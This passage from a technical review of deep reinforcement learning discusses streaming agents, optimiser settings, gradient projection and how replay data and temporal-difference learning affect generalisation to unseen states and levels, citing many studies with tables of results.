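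Gogianu and colleagues name two conditions for robust learning. The derivative of the loss must be bounded, and the optimiser must adjust each weight's update for its variance, as Adam does. C51 meets the first condition because the derivative of its loss with respect to each output score is a difference between two probabilities, so its magnitude cannot exceed 1. With a plain squared error, the derivative is proportional to the TD error, which is unbounded. They also built Adaptive Q(λ), which combines variance adjustment with eligibility traces. It approached twice the human baseline on the same games and beat existing methods on every measure they used.

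These results seem to contradict the near-zero score of DQN1, which also uses Adam. Several differences in settings could explain this:

- **The loss.** Elsayed and colleagues built DQN1 on CleanRL, a code library whose standard Atari DQN minimises a plain squared error. Clipping the rewards keeps TD errors smaller but does not limit them, because a runaway value estimate can still produce a huge error.
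- **Adam's small constant.** Adam divides each update by the recent gradient size plus a constant $\varepsilon$. The search for DQN1 tried values between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-6}$. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a C51 agent with replay that uses about $3.1\times10^{-4}$, over 300 times the top of that range.
- **Normalisation.** DQN1 has no layer normalisation, and its only treatment of inputs is to divide pixel values by 255.
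- **Selection.** The researchers chose configurations from three runs of 12.5 million frames each and rejected any configuration that diverged once.

The constant matters because, when it is too small, Adam turns weak, noisy gradients into full-size steps. If a weight's gradient is usually about $10^{-5}$ and we ignore momentum, Adam with $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ moves the weight by about $\alpha$ at every step, however uninformative the gradient. With $\varepsilon = 3.1\times10^{-4}$, it moves the weight by about $0.03\alpha$. If the gradient then jumps to 0.01, the weight moves by $32\alpha$ with the small constant and $16\alpha$ with the large one. A batch would average out some of this noise, but a streaming agent has to rely on its optimiser to limit it.

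This makes $\varepsilon$ a good candidate, but only a test on DQN1 itself would show whether it caused the failure. Normalisation is another candidate. Nilaksh and colleagues trained a "streaming DQN" with the normalisation from Stream-Q, a target network and plain gradient descent. After 100 million frames on 26 Atari games, its interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of the scores) was 0.32, compared with 0.44 for Stream-Q, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. An agent can therefore learn from single transitions without Adam or a bounded update, as long as its signals and layers have a stable scale.

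### Making more of correlated samples

In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) address correlation directly. They add a second learning task, self-predictive representations (SPR), in which the network predicts its own internal features for the next five steps. The network can then learn from each transition even when the TD error contains little information.

Consecutive transitions produce similar gradients for this task too, so the network may overfit to recent experience. To counter this, the researchers keep a running average $m$ of past SPR gradients and remove the part of each new gradient $g$ that points the same way:

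$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top m}{\lVert m\rVert^2}\,m .$$

If $g$ and $m$ have a cosine similarity of 0.95, the projection leaves only 31% of the gradient's length. The agent therefore learns mainly from what is new in each transition. The projection applies only to the SPR gradients, so the TD updates remain as correlated as before.

The team added SPR to three streaming agents, including QRC(λ), a 2025 algorithm that corrects the gradient of TD learning to make it more stable. The interquartile means over five seeds per game were:

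| Benchmark | QRC(λ) | With SPR | With SPR and orthogonal gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 40 million frames | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| MinAtar, 5 million frames | 33.9 | 37.6 | 43.1 |
| Octax, 20 million frames | 12.5 | 19.1 | 23.2 |

On Atari, nearly all the gain came from the extra task. Using orthogonal gradients, which removes the repeated part of the gradients, added almost nothing. The QRC(λ) baseline had barely learned, which inflates the improvement. On MinAtar and Octax, a set of simple games, the orthogonal gradients seemed to help more, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. These results are weak evidence that correlation is the main obstacle.

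Adding SPR to Stream-Q at first lowered its Atari score from 0.23 to 0.13. The SPR and TD updates often pushed the shared weights in opposite directions, and orthogonal gradients alone did not help. Also removing the part of the SPR update that lay along the TD update raised the score to 0.37. This projection addresses conflict between the two tasks and does not address correlation over time.

These agents use a target network and store five states, so they are not strictly streaming. A buffer of five transitions raised streaming DQN's score only from 0.12 to 0.13, so storage alone does not explain the gain from SPR.

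### From pretrained policies to a single robot

Learning a difficult skill from scratch with single transitions is slow, so another use of streaming is to adapt a policy that already works. *Towards Batch-to-Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents streaming versions of two standard batch algorithms for this purpose. S2AC is based on SAC, and SDAC on TD3, a related off-policy method. An agent could train in batches on a powerful machine and then switch to streaming on a small device.

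Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, tested adaptation at Yale in September 2026, using simulated robots. They trained a four-legged robot to walk to a goal with parallel PPO, then let it continue learning on a single stream. After 500,000 familiar steps, they disabled one leg, moved the goals to the side or made the floor slippery, and gave the robot 1.5 million steps to adapt. The table shows success rates over five seeds, first at the best evaluation and then averaged over the adaptation phase:

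| Method | Broken leg, best / average | Moved goals, best / average | Slippery floor, best / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy, no adaptation | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch PPO | 41% / 11% | 6% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Stream-AC with Adam | 19% / 8% | 11% / 3% | 3% / 0% |
| Stream-AC with ObGD | 94% / 64% | 81% / 31% | 42% / 11% |
| Stream-AC with Adaptive ObGD | 97% / 75% | 66% / 18% | 37% / 10% |
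| Adaptive ObGD and layer normalisation | 86% / 54% | 85% / 44% | 68% / 28% |

Adaptive ObGD, the 2024 optimiser with an Adam-like adjustment for each weight, fluctuated less than ObGD between evaluations. Continual backpropagation, which resets the network's least useful units, recovered soonest after the goals moved but did not reach a higher peak.

The Adam version lacked both bounded updates and eligibility traces, so the experiment cannot separate their effects on the gap between Adam and ObGD. The best scores are the highest of 150 evaluations, which makes brief successes look better than they are. The stated friction coefficient for the slippery floor is −1.8, but a real floor's friction coefficient cannot be negative.

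Results on manipulation were weaker. With the walking robot's settings, the policies quickly diverged even before anything changed, and the researchers had to retune ObGD's limit extensively. When they moved the goal in a cube-pushing task, the version with layer normalisation peaked at 78% success, but every version then declined to about 20%. A humanoid robot with impaired joints reached at most 25% success on a box-carrying task, compared with 8% for the unadapted policy. Vitchutripop and colleagues suspect that noisy single-sample updates adapt less well on complex tasks, and the humanoid has more than twice as many action dimensions as the four-legged robot.

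They did not check whether the robots could still do the original task afterwards, so the study does not measure forgetting.

Streaming agents also need memory when one observation does not reveal the full state. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) uses a recurrent network that carries its gradient information forward at each step, so the agent can train its memory without storing the trajectory. This takes little computation because each hidden unit connects only to itself over time.

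### Correlation or update size

Stream-X, Intentional Updates and C51 learn from data in their original order, which is the strongest evidence that correlation is not the main obstacle. DQN1 fails on the same kind of stream, so the difference must come from how the algorithms handle each transition. The ablations suggest that update size is especially important on Ant and *Enduro*. Normalisation mattered more on other tasks, but it too keeps errors and gradients on a predictable scale.

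The buffer-size sweep cannot separate the correlation explanation from the averaging explanation, because both predict poor results with small buffers. Small buffers hold correlated data, unlike large ones, and correlated samples also make averaging ineffective.

Correlation also does much less harm when each update is small. In the two-state regression by Bresler and colleagues, with long stays in each state, the average weight had the wrong sign at a step size of 0.1 but was close to the correct value at 0.001. The harm comes from many updates in the same direction, and their combined effect depends on the size of each update and the length of the run.

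Even if each update is bounded, many updates can add up to a large change. Stream-Q's step size is 0.0003, so over 450 steps in one room a weight could move by up to 0.135 if every update had the same sign and the maximum size. By comparison, the initial weights in an ordinary layer with 256 inputs lie between about −0.06 and 0.06. Real updates are usually well below the maximum, but they could still overwrite what the network knows about other rooms. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that bounding updates may reduce interference, but their experiments do not test this. The friction test does not show whether the network retains what it learned, because fast relearning would produce similar return curves.

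A direct test would train agents one transition at a time on the same recorded experience, once in order and once shuffled, with identical optimisers and a single use of each transition. The obstacle would be update size if ordinary Adam failed on both, and correlation if it failed only on the ordered data. Testing the agents on earlier situations would show whether bounded updates protect old skills or only keep training stable.

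## How correlated training affects generalisation

An agent can train stably, forget nothing it has learned and still fail in states a few steps from its usual path. Ordinary tests don't detect this, because the agent starts each episode in a familiar state and its own policy then leads it through other familiar states.

Researchers use three kinds of test to expose the problem. They can put the agent in an unvisited state, such as a ledge in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* that its policy never uses. They can give it a new start, such as the third room instead of the first. Or they can test it on an unseen level, such as a newly generated maze. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) also distinguishes reachable from unreachable states. A state is reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it from one of the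 training starts. More experience could in principle cover every reachable state, but never an unreachable one, such as a room in a new maze.

Correlated experience might cause failures in these tests by narrowing coverage, leaving the network with features that suit old or unrepresentative data, or leading it to memorise individual states.

### Failures a few steps off the usual path

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DQN agent with prioritised replay for about 50 million actions on *Amidar*, a game in which the player scores by moving along the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The researchers then gave the agent control partway through games that people or other agents were playing, or after 10 or 20 random actions of its own. They also built an editable copy of the game and created unreachable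 states by shifting or removing enemies, moving the player's starting position, adding a line to the grid or marking a few lines as already covered.

In one example, marking a single line as covered cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, although this put the agent closer to finishing the level. With covered lines or a moved start, it mostly stood still and often lost before covering any line. The altered games were not much harder, since agents trained on these two versions earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward. The failing agent also overestimated the value of every kind of unfamiliar state, while its errors in normal play were small and scattered around zero.

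Random batches from a buffer evidently did not prevent this, but wider experience helped. Starting every training episode with 50 random actions, roughly three seconds of play, nearly doubled the agent's reward from human starting points and in all the altered games. Shrinking the network's fully connected layers also helped, but training until the normal score stopped rising made generalisation slightly worse. These 2018 results come from one game and an agent that is now long out of date. They are evidence about coverage, because the researchers varied the range of the agent's experience and not the order of its samples.

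### Rules that hold only on the usual path

Narrow coverage also teaches an agent false rules. Suppose an agent always arrives at a locked door with the key. In its data, standing at the door is enough to predict a reward, so the network can learn to ignore the key. If it does, the agent will keep walking into the door when placed there without the key.

*Bad Habits* (2023) describes policy confounding, in which an agent, by following certain trajectories, learns correlations that no longer hold when it leaves them. *Breaking Habits* (2025) uses the term "out-of-trajectory generalisation" for coping with other trajectories in the same environment, rather than with changes in rewards, observations or dynamics.

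Shuffling cannot remove a false rule that fits every stored transition. The network needs transitions that contradict the rule, such as early failures to open the door without the key. Keeping data from a worse policy in the buffer can therefore help, because it includes those failures.

False rules can also make an agent fail on unseen levels. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. Each of four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent on a different arm. Along the best paths, each colour always goes with the same correct move, so the network can pick the move from the colour alone. Over 100 seeds, a PPO agent mastered all four levels but failed on a new colour. An agent that also trained from the other arms saw every colour with every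 move and did much better on the new colour.

The variance formulas from earlier sections show why more steps on the same levels help so little. Suppose that a share $c$ of the variance of an update depends on the level, and that the rest is independent at each step. For $n$ samples spread over $L$ training levels, the variance of the average, measured against the average over all possible levels, is

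$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x) = \sigma^2\left[\frac{c}{L} + \frac{1-c}{n}\right].$$

With $c = 0.1$, 200 levels and 25 million steps, the effective sample size is about 2,000. Further training on the same levels hardly raises it, but doubling the number of levels doubles it. Perfectly shuffling the replay buffer does not remove this limit. The calculation covers only the noise in an average update, so a flexible network that fits all 200 levels exactly could generalise worse than this sample size implies.

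### What wider replay data change

Weltevrede and colleagues (2023) directly varied the contents of the replay buffer. They trained a DQN agent for 500,000 steps to reach a goal in a small grid world of four rooms. The 40 starting states differed in the agent's position and direction, the goal and the doorways. The buffer kept every transition. The agent began with random actions, whose share fell to 1% over 50,000 to 500,000 steps, depending on the setting. They ran each setting with 100 seeds.

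All versions did about equally well on the training starts. The agents that explored for longer had learned the best action in more of the reachable states and did better from new positions in the same rooms. They also did better when the doorways were in places that did not appear in any training start. The wider buffer could not contain any of those states, so the network must have learned something that carried over to them.

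A further experiment changed only how the agent sampled from its replay buffer. The researchers compared the usual uniform sampling with a method that gives every distinct state-action pair an equal chance, however often the agent recorded it. They trained both versions for a million steps and lowered exploration over the first half.

With the usual method, test performance began to fall after 500,000 steps, when about half of the agent's actions so far had been random. The random share would have fallen to about a quarter by the end of training in a buffer that kept everything, and to 1% in one that held only the last 500,000 steps. The alternative method kept the mix of data broad, and its test performance kept improving. It learned slightly more slowly and did worse than the usual method only from the starting states used in training. In this case the recent, nearly optimal data lowered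 test performance and the old exploratory data helped, contrary to the usual worry about stale data in a buffer.

The benefit of training on a wide buffer was mostly in the network's features. The researchers froze the layers up to the first fully connected one and retrained a new output layer on narrow data from a nearly optimal policy. The retrained agents recovered their training scores and their original test performance, so those first trained on a wide buffer still did better in testing.

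A more varied buffer is not always better, because its targets also have to be accurate. In the 2024 study, Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN on 200 layouts of the four-room task and tested it on 200 unreachable ones, with 20 seeds. Adding a small share of random transitions to the buffer left training performance unchanged and slightly improved test performance. It also increased the average error in the value estimates over all reachable states, probably because the targets for exploratory transitions often rely on actions the agent has never tried.

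Explore-Go begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, then trains the agent only on what follows, as if the episode had started there. The agent therefore learns from many more starting points, and its targets are more accurate because its own policy generates the rest of each trajectory. Both DQN and PPO did better on the unseen layouts with Explore-Go, although they trained on less data for the same number of environment steps and PPO's training score was lower.

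*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents EDE, a value-based method in which parallel workers keep exploring at different rates throughout training. Weltevrede and colleagues tested this form of exploration on its own and found that it covered more states and actions than Explore-Go but had larger value errors and generalised worse. Raising DQN's exploration bonus also made the buffer more varied, but the values were no more accurate and the agent again generalised worse than Explore-Go. They acknowledge that these results do not fully prove a trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Most of their tasks involve reaching a location.

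In both studies, DQN drew random batches in every condition, so the gains came from the data the agent trained on, not from decorrelation. Neither study compared agents trained on the same data in different orders.

### Features left over from early data

A network can reach perfect training performance but still learn poor features. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) tested this on image classification, where they could control the data exactly. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images for 2,500 epochs (passes through the data). During the first 1,000 epochs, they altered the training set and gradually returned it to normal. The last 1,500 epochs used the full, correct data in every case.

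| Alteration during the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn every epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Only part of the images, growing steadily | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The last row is closest to the situation of an online agent, which starts by training repeatedly on a narrow slice of its environment. Every condition used the same number of updates per epoch, so a small early data set was reused heavily. The experiment therefore varies narrowness and reuse together, and it does not involve temporal correlation within batches.

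The researchers propose that the network keeps old features if they are good enough. To test this, they trained on altered data for 700 epochs and then on normal data for another 800. They judged the early features by how well a simple classifier on top of them could label normal images. Features that gave about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, apparently because the network replaced them. Features that gave about 60% markedly reduced final test accuracy. If the network had simply lost its ability to learn, known as loss of plasticity, it should have done worst after the least useful early training, so this is unlikely to be the main cause. The effect also differs from the primacy bias, which damages training performance as well.

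Their remedy, Iterated Relearning (ITER), periodically trains a new network to copy the current agent's policy and values, then continues training the copy. The new network is never trained on the early data. On six games with separate training and test levels, ITER raised the average test score of both PPO and a strongly regularised PPO variant, over five runs per game. In *Climber* it improved test performance without improving training performance, as the explanation predicts.

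This is weaker evidence than the image experiment, because copying a network into a new one of the same design can improve test accuracy even when the data never changes. One version of ITER stored recent transitions for the copying stage. The size of this store was hard to tune, as it is for replay buffers, because a small store led to overfitting and a large one contained data from old policies.

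### Why less interference can mean less transfer

Earlier sections treated interference mostly as a harm, but generalisation depends on the same mechanism. In the notation used there, with $k(s,s')$ for the overlap between the gradients at two states, the estimate for a state $s'$ that never appears in training ends up at roughly

$$V(s') \approx V_0(s') + \eta\sum_t \delta_t\,k(s_t,s'),$$

where $V_0$ is the network's output before training. If the overlap with every training state is zero, $V(s')$ never moves from its random starting value. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) makes the same point, that a network without interference between states cannot extrapolate at all.

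In the earlier worked example, training on state A raised the estimate for state B to 0.6, which was harmful because B's target was −1. If an unseen state had B's features and a target of 1, the same shift would have removed 60% of its error. Tile coding can prevent the shift, but the unseen state's estimate would then have stayed at 0. Localised learning therefore helps an agent remember what it has learned, but it can also stop the agent from applying that knowledge to new states.

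TD learning by itself seems to push networks towards local generalisation. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) offers a reason. Suppose there are no rewards, the discount factor is 1, and the network's estimates along a path are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each estimate is one higher than the last, so every TD error is +1, and an update that raises all neighbouring estimates reduces the error everywhere. If the estimates are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign. An update that raises one estimate and its neighbours then raises some that should fall, so learning goes better if the network separates them.

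In experiments on three Atari games with 10 runs each, one update also reduced the error on states up to about 10 steps away when the network learned by regression towards a trained agent's values. With Q-learning, the reduction on neighbouring states was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, targets that relied more on observed rewards and less on bootstrapping made the gradients of neighbouring states more alike.

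To test generalisation to unseen situations, the researchers designed a game in which an agent uncovers an image piece by piece and guesses what it shows. They used new images as the unseen levels. Among value-based agents, less interference was weakly associated with a larger generalisation gap. In ordinary image classifiers, less interference went with a smaller gap, with a correlation above 0.9, so low interference is not bad in itself. The number of training images explained nearly all of the gap in most of the experiments, and the researchers did not manipulate interference directly.

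One of Bengio and colleagues' results also complicates Igl and colleagues' account. Updates spread more to neighbouring states when an agent learned to play from scratch than when a network learned from a fixed store of an expert's games. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the narrow early data may act as a natural curriculum. Starting with narrow data could help a network share what it learns between nearby states, even if the resulting features are poor in other ways.

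Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the same tendency mathematically. They split the error in a value function into patterns over the states. Each pattern has a number $\lambda$ that measures how much of it remains after one step of the policy. A pattern that is equal in all states has $\lambda = 1$, and one that flips its sign at every step has $\lambda = -1$. For a table of values, the part of the error that follows a given pattern shrinks over training time $t$ in proportion to

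$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)} .$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the error shrinks at a rate of 0.01 for the constant pattern and 1.99 for the alternating one, so TD learning removes the alternating error about 200 times faster. If the agent learned from actual returns instead, all patterns would shrink at a rate of 1. The smooth patterns are the most likely to carry over to similar new states, but TD learning fits them last, after the network has already formed its features on jagged targets.

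One study tested whether deep networks become more like lookup tables during training. It updated a network on one state at a time and recorded how the values of all the other states changed. The matrix of these changes has rank 1 if every update produces the same pattern, and full rank for a lookup table, where each update changes only one state. In Atari games with frequent rewards, the rank rose well above its initial level within about five million frames, so DQN became more like a table. The rank stayed low in games where the agent received no rewards.

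They also trained PPO and DAAC, which uses separate networks for the policy and the values, on 10 levels each of a set of generated games. In all the games, DAAC's value network had a higher rank than the policy networks, at least early in training. Neither method has a replay buffer, so replay cannot explain the difference. The mathematical analysis averages the update over all states, so it doesn't depend on the order of samples either. Bootstrapping is the more likely cause, and correlated samples are at most a further influence.

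An agent can avoid the trade-off by learning with one network and generalising with another. Lyle and colleagues trained a new network to copy a finished PPO policy on stored data. The copy's generalisation gap was never larger than the original's, and its test performance was clearly better in five of the games. The copy was trained without either the jagged TD targets or the shifting data that Igl and colleagues blame, so the result does not show which of the two harmed the original's generalisation.

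### On-policy and replay methods on held-out levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, the standard benchmark for testing agents on unseen levels. In each of its 16 games, a program generates new layouts, graphics and objects for every level. In the usual easy version, an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then plays other levels. The gap between training and test scores has persisted through several generations of methods, and *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still reports significant differences for PPO in all 16 games.

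If replay and bootstrapping encourage memorisation, value-based agents should generalise worse than policy-gradient agents. Results from 2023 partly support this. EDE improved on an earlier value-based method in nearly every game where value-based methods made progress, but it remained far behind policy-gradient methods in *Chaser*, *Maze*, *Heist* and *Miner*. The paper attributes this gap to the long-range planning these games require, not to the replay buffer.

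In contrast to earlier results, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports that a Q-learning agent with restrained value growth did better on unseen levels than the PPO baseline from the original benchmark, particularly in games with very varied graphics and layouts. The method targets unstable values and does little for exploration, and its gains were smaller where exploration was the main difficulty. These results suggest that part of the earlier deficit came from unstable bootstrapping, which a designer can fix without giving up replay. However, the PPO baseline dates from 2019, so the comparison does not cover the best on-policy methods.

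These comparisons also depend on how the researchers pick the agent's actions at test time. An agent with a policy can sample an action from its probabilities or always take the most probable one, which is the greedy choice. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO for 8 million steps on eight of the games and tested each agent in both ways on the same 100 held-out levels, alongside random play. The table gives the average returns over six runs for five of them:

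| Game | Random play | PPO, sampled actions | PPO, greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StarPilot* | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| *FruitBot* | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| *CoinRun* | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| *Miner* | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| *Heist* | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In *Miner*, the same network scored five times as much as random play when it sampled its actions, and only half as much when it acted greedily. A greedy agent can repeat a failing path forever, while a sampling agent sometimes escapes it, although Keshari did not isolate this cause. Keshari also checked the published code of 12 earlier projects. All 11 that tested on held-out levels sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, and nine of them did so without explicitly choosing to at test time.

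The difference matters for replay because value-based agents normally act greedily, with at most a few random actions. *Impoola* (2025), for example, evaluates PPO and DQN on training and held-out levels, and according to Keshari its code samples actions for PPO and chooses them greedily for DQN. A gap between two such agents reflects how they choose actions as well as how they learn.

*Heist*, in which the agent collects keys to open locks, is the clearest case of memorised levels. Keshari trained some agents for 25 million steps with 256 parallel environments instead of 16. Their average return on training levels rose to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play. On held-out levels it was 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. Since the reward is either 0 or 10, the agents solved about 69% of the training levels and 30% of the new ones. They had no replay buffer to overfit and collected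 data from many environments at once, but all of that data came from the same 200 levels.
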